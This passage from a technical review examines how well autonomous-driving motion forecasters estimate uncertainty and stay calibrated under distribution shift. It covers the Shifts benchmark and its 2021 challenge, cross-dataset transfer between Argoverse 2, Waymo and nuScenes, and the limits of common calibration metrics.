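Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. In the T-junction example, counting only the end position, the forecaster that predicts both turns scores about 1.2 and the one that predicts the straight path scores 50.5.

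The cNLL score depends much more on distance than on confidence. A single path that is one metre off throughout scores 12.5, and one that is ten metres off scores 1,250, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate the average. If one of five forecast paths is perfect, spreading confidence evenly over all five raises the score by at most $\ln 5$, or 1.6, compared with being certain of the right path. A single path that is half a metre off throughout scores 3.1. A low cNLL is therefore weak evidence that the path confidences are calibrated.

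### Retention curves

To test the uncertainty scores, Malinin and colleagues used retention curves, which imitate a vehicle that can ask a human for the right answer when it is unsure:

1. Sort the forecasts from most to least uncertain.
2. Replace the most uncertain forecast with the true path, so that its error becomes 0, and recalculate the average error over all forecasts.
3. Repeat until no forecasts are left.
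4. Plot the average error against the share of forecasts kept, and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

Suppose a forecaster makes five forecasts with errors of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 metres, an average of 2. If its uncertainty scores rank the errors perfectly, the 5-metre error is replaced first and the average falls to 1. With a random ranking, each replacement removes 2 metres of error on average. The table, which gives errors in metres, also includes a second forecaster with errors half as large and a random ranking.

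| Forecasts kept | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster, perfect ranking | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| First forecaster, random ranking | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second forecaster, random ranking | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second forecaster has the smallest area, even though its uncertainty scores are useless. Malinin and colleagues intended the area to combine accuracy with ranking quality because they consider the two equally important. A random ranking always gives an area of half the average error, so dividing the measured area by that value roughly measures the ranking alone. This ratio is 64% for the first forecaster's perfect ranking and 100% for any random one. The best possible ratio depends on how unequal the errors are, so small differences between forecasters mean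 little.

Like mAP, the area depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show overconfidence.

### The baseline forecasters of 2021

Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of network. Both take an overhead picture of the scene as input and predict a path one position at a time. The behavioural-cloning model (BC) does this with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the path so far from each step to the next. The deep imitative model (DIM) uses a normalizing flow. A procedure called Robust Imitative Planning turns one or more copies of either network into a forecast:

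1. Each copy draws ten paths at random from its predicted distribution.
2. Every copy calculates the log-probability of every path, and the procedure averages these values over the copies.
3. The five paths with the highest averages become the forecast, and a softmax turns their averages into confidences.
4. The mean of those five averages, with its sign reversed, is the uncertainty score.

The table gives the results on the evaluation data. Displacement is the confidence-weighted error in metres. Area is the area under the cNLL retention curve for all evaluation scenes, also given in brackets as a percentage of the random value. AUROC, in percent, measures how well the uncertainty score separates shifted scenes from familiar ones, and guessing would give 50%.

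| Forecaster | Displacement: familiar | Displacement: shifted | cNLL: familiar | cNLL: shifted | Area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one copy | 1.104 | 1.407 | 60.2 | 98.8 | 12.9 (38%) | 52.8 |
| BC, five copies | 1.028 | 1.299 | 57.8 | 95.0 | 10.6 (32%) | 52.1 |
| DIM, one copy | 1.551 | 1.883 | 50.5 | 76.0 | 14.3 (52%) | 51.8 |
| DIM, five copies | 1.424 | 1.754 | 51.2 | 78.9 | 15.2 (53%) | 50.9 |

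An ensemble of five BC networks reduced the gap between familiar and shifted scenes from 0.303 to 0.271 metres. But it also reduced the error in Moscow, so the error in shifted scenes was still 26% higher, compared with 27% for a single network. For DIM, the gap hardly changed.

DIM had a better likelihood than BC but a worse weighted error. Malinin and colleagues suggest that DIM's paths vary more, which helps when a vehicle does something unexpected and hurts when it simply drives on. Five copies of DIM had a slightly worse likelihood than one, and for both models five copies had a worse likelihood than three. This may be because five copies produce 50 candidate paths instead of 30, so the five paths with the highest log-probabilities are more likely to be near duplicates of the most common behaviour and leave out a rarer turn.

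The loss of accuracy also depends on which unfamiliar places are tested. The single BC network's error was 0.157 metres higher in the three development towns than in Moscow, about half the increase seen in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. An engineer who relied on the development data would have underestimated the loss of accuracy in those two cities.

### Why the scores found errors but missed the shift

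The uncertainty score mostly measures how widely a network's own predicted paths spread. For a parked car in any city, the five predicted paths are tightly bunched and have high probabilities, so the score is low. For a car approaching a junction at speed, the score is high in both Moscow and Tel Aviv. Disagreement between ensemble members, which should be higher in an unfamiliar place, also raises the score, but the averaging mixes it with the ordinary spread. Malinin and colleagues likewise suggest that uncertainty about what drivers will do is large in every scene and hides the effect of the shift.

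A simple example gives numbers close to the published ones. Suppose half of the cars are parked and half are moving, with equal numbers of each in familiar and shifted scenes. Forecasts are wrong by 0.1 metres for parked cars everywhere, and for moving cars by 2.1 metres in Moscow and 2.7 metres elsewhere, so the average errors are 1.1 and 1.4 metres. If a forecaster gives every moving car a high uncertainty score and every parked car a low one, its AUROC for detecting the shift is exactly 50%. But its retention area is 0.34, compared with 0.63 for a random ranking, because the score separates large errors from small ones.

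This forecaster's uncertainty is the same in Moscow and elsewhere, although its errors on moving cars are 29% larger outside Moscow. If its predicted spread is right in Moscow, it is too narrow elsewhere, which makes the forecaster overconfident there. A low AUROC alone would not show overconfidence, since a forecaster whose errors did not grow would also have an AUROC near 50%. The benchmark's forecasters made larger errors in shifted scenes, so overconfidence is plausible, but Malinin and colleagues did not compare the predicted spread with the actual errors.

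The weather-forecasting data in the Shifts benchmark support the idea that detecting shift and finding errors need different scores. For temperature, a score based only on disagreement within an ensemble detected shifted data with an AUROC of 79.9%, compared with 66.0% for total uncertainty, but total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying acceptable predictions.

The combined retention area is also a weaker test of shifted scenes than it looks. The published averages imply that only about a fifth of the evaluated forecasts came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so the area mostly measures performance in dry Moscow.

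### The 2021 challenge

Yandex and researchers from Oxford and Cambridge turned the benchmark into a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, entrants received the training and development data in July 2021 and the evaluation data in October. The evaluation data did not include the true paths or any indication of place or weather, so entrants could not treat the shifted scenes separately. The deadline was 7 November, and the three best entries in each track won $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports that 50 participants from 13 countries took part across the three tracks and 17 teams and individuals reached the evaluation phase.

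The organisers ranked entries by the area under the cNLL retention curve. In the table, the brackets again show the percentage of the random value, and the last column shows the displacement error of the best of the five paths.

| Entry | Area | cNLL | Weighted displacement | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, five BC copies | 10.57 (32%) | 65.1 | 1.082 | 0.824 |
| First: SBTeam | 2.57 (33%) | 15.7 | 1.850 | 0.526 |
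| Second: Alexey and Dmitry | 2.62 (34%) | 15.6 | 1.326 | 0.495 |
| Third: NTU_CMLab_Mira | 8.64 (28%) | 61.9 | 1.017 | 0.799 |

The two leading entries reduced the area to a quarter of the baseline's, but nearly all of the improvement came from more accurate predicted paths. Compared with a random ranking, their uncertainty scores were about as useful as the baseline's. The second-place entry had a slightly better cNLL, so the ranking of errors still decided first place.

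*Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes the winning entry, a forecaster built entirely from transformers. The forecaster estimated uncertainty by error regression, in which a network learns to predict how wrong the forecast will be.

For the second entry, Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, represented lanes, crossings and tracks as a graph instead of a picture. A transformer turned the graph into five paths, and the training loss was the likelihood score on which the ranking depended. For uncertainty, they used a Gaussian process on top of a separately trained network. If $\Phi(x)$ is a list of 2,048 numbers that describe scene $x$, the uncertainty is

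$$U(x) = \Phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\Phi(x),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ gives low values to scenes that resemble many training scenes and higher values to unusual ones. Pustynnikov and Eremeev conclude that the model can detect unfamiliar examples, but their evidence is a plot in which uncertainty rises with error. On the challenge leaderboard, the entry's AUROC for detecting the shift was 54.0%, and the winner's was 53.1%.

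Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, kept the BC design but replaced its image network and added displacement errors to the training loss. Their entry had the lowest weighted displacement, but its likelihood was almost as bad as the baseline's. This combination is expected when training favours paths close to the average outcome.

The winner's best path was much closer to the truth than the baseline's, but its weighted displacement was much worse, so it must have given a lot of confidence to paths that vehicles did not take. Some spread of confidence is appropriate at a junction, where a vehicle could take several paths, but the second entry had equally good paths and a far lower weighted error. Entrants had little reason to improve their path confidences, because the ranking used cNLL, which penalises poorly distributed confidence only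 lightly.

### Training uncertainty to follow error

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, added a term to the training loss that links uncertainty to error. It sorts forecasts into four groups by whether their displacement error is below 1.6 metres and whether their certainty is above a threshold. The forecasts that should be common are the accurate and certain ones, $n_{AC}$, and the inaccurate and uncertain ones, $n_{IU}$. With $n$ forecasts in total, the extra loss is

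$$L = -\log\frac{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}{n}.$$

If 50 of 100 forecasts are accurate and certain and 25 are inaccurate and uncertain, the loss is $-\log 0.75$. Training requires a loss that changes smoothly, so Kose and colleagues replaced the counts with sums that depend on each forecast's error and certainty.

The correlation between BC's uncertainty and its error rose from 0.48 to 0.57, and the area under the retention curve for weighted displacement fell from 0.416 to 0.330. Most of this improvement came from the ranking, as the area fell from 56% to 45% of the random value while the weighted error fell only from 1.481 to 1.456 metres. The results for DIM were similar, and the ranking improved in shifted scenes too. However, DIM's error in shifted scenes fell only from 1.523 to 1.514 metres, compared with a fall from 1.465 to 1.388 metres in familiar scenes.

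These results required giving accurate and certain forecasts triple weight in the loss. Without that weighting, BC's error rose by 27% to 1.880 metres, though Kose and colleagues call this slightly higher. Their BC baseline was also weak. Even the improved version did not match either result that Malinin and colleagues had reported for a single BC network: an error of 1.107 metres and a retention area of 0.268 on the development data, and 1.164 metres and 0.293 on the evaluation data.

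Kose and colleagues say they aim for calibration, meaning that uncertainty should rise and fall with error. Their tests measure how well uncertainty tracks error, but not whether the uncertainty is the right size.

### One score for error and another for novelty

In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used separate scores for expected error and novelty. They trained a newer forecaster, HiVT, on the Moscow data. HiVT describes each vehicle's situation with 128 numbers, and they then added two small modules that take these numbers as input. The first is a network that predicts the weighted displacement error. The second is a mixture of six bell-shaped distributions fitted to the Moscow descriptions, which gives a high novelty score to any description that is improbable under the mixture.

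The table compares these modules with earlier types of scores, all on the same forecaster. The area is calculated for weighted displacement, and a perfect ranking would give 0.190.

| Score | AUROC for shift (%) | Area | Percentage of random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path confidence | 54.6 | 0.440 | 82% |
| Gaussian process | 52.6 | 0.265 | 49% |
| Likelihood under the predicted spread | 50.3 | 0.244 | 46% |
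| Predicted error | 52.3 | 0.232 | 43% |
| Novelty | 56.8 | 0.440 | 82% |

The predicted error ranked forecasts almost as well as possible but barely changed with the city. The novelty score detected the shift best, though still poorly, and was nearly useless for ranking errors. Together the modules add 0.14 milliseconds (about 5%) to each forecast, far less than an ensemble would.

The predicted error worked about as well in unfamiliar scenes as in familiar ones, with areas of 44% and 43% of the random value. A network can therefore learn in Moscow which situations are hard, and most of that knowledge still applies in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Because the module predicts an error in metres, it is also easy to test its calibration by checking whether the predicted errors are large enough in the new cities. HiVT's actual error rose from 1.031 metres in familiar scenes to 1.234 in shifted ones.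 The forecaster would be overconfident if its average predicted error did not rise as much, but Wiederer and colleagues report only how well the predicted errors rank the scenes.

They also trained a version for the challenge's own measure, which reached an area of 2.21, better than the winner's 2.57. The improvement again came from accuracy, since its cNLL was 12.0 and its area was 37% of the random value. The main version predicts the spread of each path instead of fixing it at one metre, which a forecaster must do to express near certainty about a parked car.

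### Detecting the shift from gradients

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised the AUROC on the evaluation data from 56.8% to 71.0%. Their method aims only at detecting shift. It uses the fact that a vehicle has already observed the first five seconds of each track and can check a forecast of them:

1. Take a trained forecaster and freeze the part that describes the scene.
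2. Split each observed track in two, and train a new output network to predict the second half from the first.
3. In use, make this prediction and calculate its loss, the negative log-likelihood of the observed second half.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that enter the output network's last layer. The length of this gradient is the novelty score.

The forecaster does not change. Using the loss as the score gave an AUROC of only 51.0%, so nearly all the information about the shift was in the gradient. De Vita and colleagues explain that the gradient also reflects how much the network's internal description would have to change to fit the track.

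The formula for a bell-shaped prediction suggests a more specific reason. For one coordinate with error $e$ and predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is $e^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln\sigma$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $|e|/\sigma^2$. An error of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres has almost the same loss as an error of 0.97 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, but the gradient is nearly eight times as large in the second case because the prediction was more confident. If the same holds in the full network, a high score partly indicates confident errors about movement that the vehicle has already observed. That would be a direct sign of overconfidence in unfamiliar scenes, but De Vita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

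The score could also reflect something less relevant, the quality of the vehicle tracks. Perception software produces these tracks, and it may follow vehicles less smoothly in a new city or in snow. Jerky tracks would be hard to predict even if people drove exactly as they do in Moscow. The paper gives no retention areas for Shifts, so an engineer cannot tell whether the scenes with high scores were the ones with bad forecasts.

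On Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues created a shift by removing one kind of movement from the training data. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for fast driving. But the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts, and results varied more between training runs. They suspect that training had not converged after they removed so much data. In such a case, an engineer who set an alarm for large gradients would miss many of the unfamiliar movements, and would need labelled examples of the shift to discover that the alarm should respond to small gradients instead.

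## Motion forecasters moved between datasets, cities and road layouts

One company's fleet recorded all the data in the Shifts benchmark. Moving a forecaster between datasets from different companies also changes the sensors, the tracking software, the map format and the criteria for choosing which vehicles to forecast. Errors then often rise by half or more. There is less evidence about confidence, because most of these experiments measured only the distance between predicted and actual positions.

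### One protocol for Argoverse 2 and Waymo

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three forecasters on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo's motion data, then did the reverse. Argoverse 2 supplies five seconds of history and asks for the next six, while Waymo supplies 1.1 seconds and asks for the next eight. The researchers therefore gave both datasets the same task:

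- The forecaster receives five seconds of history and predicts 4.1 seconds, which uses the full length of a Waymo scene.
- The map contains only lane centre lines and crosswalks.
- Each scene has one target, which is never the recording vehicle and stays visible throughout.

This left 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo.

Two of the forecasters, QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million), take in tracks and lanes as lists of points. The third, EP, has about 345,000 parameters and represents tracks, lanes and forecasts as polynomial curves. One version, EP-Q, learns equally from every road user in a scene, as QCNet does, and the other, EP-F, learns mainly from the target, as Forecast-MAE does.

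The table gives the final displacement error, in metres, of the closest of six predicted paths. The results for training on Argoverse 2 come from an earlier paper, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024).

| Forecaster | Waymo test: trained on Waymo | Waymo test: trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test: trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test: trained on Waymo |
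|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.696 | 1.016 | 0.701 | 1.212 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.829 | 1.537 | 0.792 | 1.369 |
| EP-F | 0.825 | 1.379 | 0.865 | 1.333 |
| EP-Q | 0.802 | 1.150 | 0.922 | 1.196 |

Yao and colleagues measured robustness by how much a forecaster's error rose between its home dataset and the other dataset. EP-Q had the smallest rise in both directions. From Argoverse 2 to Waymo, its error rose by 25%, compared with 45% for QCNet and 94% for Forecast-MAE. But EP-Q also had the largest error on its home dataset, and QCNet still had a lower error on Waymo. EP-Q was the most accurate on Waymo only when the test counted just the most probable path.

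### Why built-in structure helped

EP describes a curve of degree $N$ by $N+1$ control points $w_n$:

$$c(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{N} w_n\binom{N}{n}\tau^n(1-\tau)^{N-n}, \qquad 0\le\tau\le 1.$$

It uses six control points for a five-second history and four for each piece of lane. The network predicts position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. These six values and the current position determine a curve of degree six, so every predicted path is smooth and starts where the vehicle is.

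The curves leave out details that differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to driving. Waymo stores many closely spaced points even along a straight lane, while Argoverse 2 stores few. A network given the points can learn to depend on their spacing, or on jitter in the recorded tracks. Four control points describe a straight lane the same way in both datasets.

EP's small size alone does not explain its robustness. A smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training data, so in 2024 Yao and colleagues tested the effect of size by shrinking QCNet to 413,000 parameters and Forecast-MAE to 313,000. EP still lost less accuracy on Waymo than either.

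When the forecasters learned only from the target road user, moving to Waymo raised the average error of the most probable path by 63% for QCNet, 62% for Forecast-MAE and 24% for EP. Learning equally from all road users reduced QCNet's rise to 46% and eliminated EP's.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a different design and also supports the case for built-in structure. Its physics-guided forecaster did better than Forecast-MAE when trained on nuPlan, a larger dataset from the makers of nuScenes, and tested on nuScenes.

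### Why the larger dataset did not help

Training on Waymo's larger dataset mostly made transfer worse by Yao and colleagues' measure, though they had expected it to help. The rise in error grew from 25% to 49% for EP-Q and from 45% to 74% for QCNet.

The first possible reason is that the Waymo task had become too easy. The makers of both datasets looked for scenes in which a road user does something hard to predict, such as braking or turning. Extending Waymo's history to five seconds may move that moment into the history the forecaster receives as input. As evidence, the researchers show that Waymo's road users stay closer to a constant velocity after the five-second mark than after the 1.1-second mark. Waymo's tracks are also cleaner than those in Argoverse 2, so the second possible reason is that a forecaster trained on Waymo is unprepared for the noisier tracks. No experiment directly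 supports either explanation.

The robustness measure compares errors on two different test sets, so an easy Waymo task makes the rise on Argoverse 2 look larger. Comparing forecasters on the same test set avoids this problem. On Waymo, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raised the error by 46% for QCNet, 85% for Forecast-MAE, 67% for EP-F and 43% for EP-Q. On Argoverse 2, training on Waymo instead raised it by 73%, 73%, 54% and 30%, respectively. By this comparison, three of the four transferred better from Waymo, the larger dataset. The exception was QCNet, which ran out of memory on Waymo, so the researchers limited its scenes to 50 road users and 80 map elements.

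Every forecaster did worse on Argoverse 2 when trained on 472,000 Waymo scenes than when trained on 200,000 scenes from Argoverse 2 itself. The comparison is not exact, because the forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds ahead instead of 4.1.

### UniTraj and the effect of more data

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, had found a clearer benefit from Waymo. They gave forecasters two seconds of history and asked for six-second forecasts. Their main score is the penalised final error, which adds a confidence penalty to the final error of the closest path:

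$$\text{penalised error} = \text{final error} + (1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the confidence of that path. The table gives this score for MTR, the largest forecaster they tested.

| Trained on | Training tracks | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

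Forecasters trained on Waymo transferred best. The datasets ranked the same when Feng and colleagues trained a smaller forecaster, AutoBot, on 30,000 tracks from each, so the amount of data was not the only reason. They attribute the rest to variety. Waymo has about twice as many turns as the other two datasets, and only 24% of its tracks are very easy to extrapolate, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. This fits the idea that Yao and colleagues made Waymo too easy, because a two-second history leaves more of the difficult driving to predict.

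Pooling the datasets helped most where data were scarce. MTR's error on nuScenes fell by a fifth, with large gains on turns, while its error on Waymo did not change.

To separate the effect of the city from that of the dataset, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 nuPlan samples from one city at a time. In Boston, the Boston-trained forecaster had a penalised error of 2.2, compared with 2.7 for the Pittsburgh-trained one and 3.5 for the one from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The Boston forecaster transferred less well to Pittsburgh than the Pittsburgh one did to Boston. Its error in Pittsburgh was 4.1, compared with 2.4 for the local forecaster.

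Further training on data from the new place helps there, but it can make a forecaster less accurate on its original dataset. When Feng and colleagues continued training an Argoverse 2 forecaster on Waymo, its error fell by 2.06 on Waymo and rose by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. A little local data can be enough. *STEP* (2025) reports that forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 did much worse on rounD, a set of drone recordings from Germany. After further training on a small part of rounD, they were about as accurate as a forecaster trained on rounD from scratch.

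Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, extended such comparisons to 24 datasets and 552 transfers. They trained one network to summarise scenes from every dataset, then described each dataset as a bell-shaped distribution of those summaries. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, which measures how poorly one approximates the other, predicted how well a forecaster would transfer. Unlike the RigCD score for camera rigs, the divergence can differ between the two directions of a transfer.

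### Probabilities for 415 paths in Boston and Singapore

Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, tried to improve a forecaster's calibration and tested it across cities. They started from CoverNet, which takes an overhead picture of the scene and assigns a probability to each of 415 fixed candidate paths. The candidate nearest to the path driven counts as correct, so a tester can calculate ECE as for any classifier.

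Manas and colleagues replaced CoverNet's last layer with a Gaussian process, which gives each candidate's score a variance as well as a mean. If $\Phi_i$ is a list of features describing training scene $i$, and $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of candidate $c$ in that scene, the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the candidate's weights satisfies

$$\Sigma_c^{-1} \approx I+\sum_i p_{i,c}(1-p_{i,c})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top}.$$

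The second-place entry to the Shifts challenge gives a scene with features $\Phi$ the variance $\Phi^{\top}\Sigma_c\Phi$, which is larger for unfamiliar scenes. The layer that computes this variance also learns a separate one for noise, such as a driver's unclear intentions.

The software draws several sets of scores at random, converts each set to probabilities and averages them. With only two candidates, a difference of 2.2 between their scores gives the favoured one a probability of 0.9. If that difference has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is only about 0.74. The forecaster should therefore become less confident in unfamiliar scenes.

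The second addition teaches the forecaster traffic rules before it learns from real driving:

1. A language model writes short programs that check whether a path obeys a rule. The rules cover staying on the road, stopping at red lights, respecting right of way and yielding to pedestrians. People review the programs.
2. The forecaster learns to predict which candidates obey the rules in each scene.
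3. It then learns from the paths vehicles actually drove, with a penalty for moving its weights away from their values in step 2. The penalty on the last layer is strongest for weights that step 2 determined most precisely.

When trained and tested on both cities together, the new forecaster had an ECE of 2%, compared with 5% for CoverNet and 3% for an earlier Gaussian-process layer without the separate noise variance. These figures varied by one or two points between training runs, so the difference between the two Gaussian-process layers may be due to chance. The rules lowered negative log-likelihood only slightly, from 3.19 to 3.15. With only the rule about staying on the road, it was 3.20, slightly worse than with no rules, although Manas and colleagues credit that rule with improving calibration.

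For the change of city they report negative log-likelihood but not ECE.

| Forecaster | Singapore test: trained in Singapore | Singapore test: trained in Boston | Boston test: trained in Boston | Boston test: trained in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer, no rules | 3.31 | 3.52 | 3.31 | 3.65 |
| Earlier layer, rules | 3.29 | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.60 |
| New layer, rules | 3.23 | 3.47 | 3.19 | 3.54 |

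When tested in Boston, the new forecaster typically gave the right candidate a probability of 4.1% if it was trained there and 2.9% if it was trained in Singapore. Spreading the probability evenly across all candidates would give each one 0.24%.

The new forecaster had the best score in three of the four tests and nearly the best in the fourth. But training in one city and testing in the other still raised its negative log-likelihood by 0.24 in Singapore and 0.35 in Boston, about as much as for the earlier layer without rules (0.21 and 0.34). By this measure, the method improved forecasts about equally whether or not the city changed, so it did not make them more resistant to the change. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the earlier layer identical figures in Singapore and Boston when it was trained and tested in the same city, which may be a copying error.

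Negative log-likelihood depends on both accuracy and calibration, so these rises do not show overconfidence. Comparing it with the average entropy of the forecaster's probabilities would help detect it, because the two are equal for a fully calibrated forecaster. If entropy stayed at 3.19 after the move while negative log-likelihood rose to 3.54, the forecaster would be overconfident. The Gaussian process might not raise the entropy enough in a new city, since such a score barely distinguished unfamiliar cities from Moscow on the Shifts data.

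### Three ways to split the same Waymo scenes

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, avoided differences between datasets by dividing about 45,000 Waymo scenes in three ways. Each time they held out about 15% of the scenes for testing:

- For background traffic, they held out scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the vehicle being forecast. They describe removing those road users from the test scenes.
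- For safety relevance, they held out scenes in which other road users were most likely to come into conflict with the vehicle.
- For road layout, they turned each map into a network of connected lanes, grouped similar networks and held out the most distinctive groups. These were mostly long, straight roads.

The table shows how much the final error of each forecaster's closest predicted path rose on the held-out scenes. It covers four forecasters and a naive one that receives only the vehicle's own past track.

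| Forecaster | Background traffic | Safety relevance | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12% | 3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | 27% | 21% | 37% |
| SceneTransformer | 23% | 8% | 17% |
| Wayformer | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| MTR | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Mean | 21% | 11% | 13% |

The naive forecaster helps to distinguish errors caused by unfamiliar scenes from errors caused by difficult ones. It receives no information about other road users, so removing background traffic cannot affect it. Its error still rose 12%, which suggests that the vehicles in those scenes were harder to predict anyway. That difficulty could account for about half of the rise in the other forecasters' error. On the held-out road layouts, the naive forecaster's error fell while the others' rose. The driving there was probably no harder, so the other forecasters likely did worse because they depended on familiar maps or traffic.

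### What the confidence penalty reveals

Navarro and colleagues report the final error with and without the penalty $(1-p)^2$. The difference is the average penalty, which is smaller when the forecaster gave more confidence to the path that turned out to be closest. In the last three columns, the first figure is for familiar validation scenes and the second is for held-out scenes.

| Forecaster | No induced shift (validation) | Background traffic | Safety relevance | Road layout |
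|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 0.694 | 0.694 / 0.694 | 0.694 / 0.695 | 0.695 / 0.694 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.472 | 0.453 / 0.570 | 0.466 / 0.490 | 0.458 / 0.504 |
| Wayformer | 0.486 | 0.475 / 0.542 | 0.479 / 0.491 | 0.483 / 0.518 |
| MTR | 0.523 | 0.516 / 0.625 | 0.519 / 0.510 | 0.529 / 0.559 |

AutoBot's penalty is the same everywhere, apart from rounding. A forecaster that gives each of six paths a confidence of 1/6 always gets a penalty of $(5/6)^2 = 0.694$, so AutoBot almost certainly gave all six paths equal confidence in every scene. This may be true only of the version tested here, because the same subtraction gives 0.81 for AutoBot on Argoverse 2 in the UniTraj results. Those results need some caution, however, because one of AutoBot's penalties there is 1.04, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

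Wayformer's penalty rose from 0.486 with no induced shift to 0.542 on the held-out background-traffic scenes. If its confidence in the closest path were the same in every scene, this would mean that confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.26. MTR's penalty rose more than Wayformer's. It also rose more in the UniTraj results, where MTR trained on Argoverse 2 had a penalty of 0.40 on Argoverse 2 and 0.64 on Waymo.

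A higher penalty can have opposite causes, and the penalty alone cannot distinguish them. The forecaster may have spread its confidence more evenly because it was less certain, which could be appropriate. Or it may have stayed just as confident in the path it rated most likely, even though that path was the closest less often, which would make it more overconfident or less underconfident.

Even the same penalty can come from a calibrated forecaster or an overconfident one. Suppose a forecaster gives two possible turns a confidence of 0.5 each, and each turn happens half the time. It is calibrated, and its penalty is always 0.25. Another forecaster gives its favourite turn 0.9 and the other 0.1, but the favourite happens only 70% of the time. It is overconfident by 0.2, yet its average penalty is also 0.25:

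$$0.7\times(1-0.9)^2+0.3\times(1-0.1)^2=0.25.$$

AutoBot shows that calibration also depends on how a right path is defined. If the predicted path closest to the actual one always counts as right, exactly one path in six is right. Giving each path a confidence of 1/6 is then perfectly calibrated in any city, but it doesn't help in choosing between the paths.

A forecaster's six predicted paths can all be wrong if a path counts as right only when it lies within a set distance of the true one. All six missed in 51% of the held-out background-traffic scenes for AutoBot and 54% for Wayformer, up from 38% and 41% in familiar scenes. The six confidences add up to 1, so they leave no probability for this outcome. If the paths are far enough apart that at most one can be right, their total confidence is too high by the share of scenes in which all six miss. When several paths lie close together,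 more than one can be right, so the published figures do not show how overconfident the forecasters were.

### Checking the predicted spread

Some forecasters also predict how widely positions should spread around a path, which allows a more direct test. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, describe it for pedestrians. If a forecast has mean position $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the true position is $x$, the tester calculates

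$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so 90% of true positions have a value below 4.61. If the predicted standard deviations were half the correct size, only 44% would. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues point out that displacement errors do not measure calibration, and that training on negative log-likelihood can make the predicted spread too narrow or too wide.

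One could make the same count for a vehicle forecaster trained on Argoverse 2, first on new Argoverse 2 scenes and then on Waymo scenes. If the forecaster predicts several paths, the region would need to cover all of them in proportion to their confidence.

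## Why confidence stays high after a shift, and what recalibration can guarantee

Detectors, segmentation models and forecasters differ greatly in design, but engineers train them in much the same way, by rewarding a high probability for the right answer on source data. This explains why their confidence can stay high in a new place. We cannot tell from unlabelled data alone how far confidence should have fallen there, so every recalibration method that doesn't use target labels depends on an added assumption.

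### What training rewards

With two classes, a network's confidence depends only on the margin $m$, the difference between their logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

A margin of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%, and a margin of 8 gives 99.97%. The usual training loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class. This loss is 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8, so a network that already separates the classes in its training data can still lower the loss by widening the margins.

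The training loss is computed only on source examples, so it doesn't penalize high confidence on a foggy image or an auto-rickshaw. The model scores these inputs using whatever features separated the source classes. If narrow upright shapes were nearly always pedestrians in the training data, the model can give a pole of the right height the score it would give a pedestrian.

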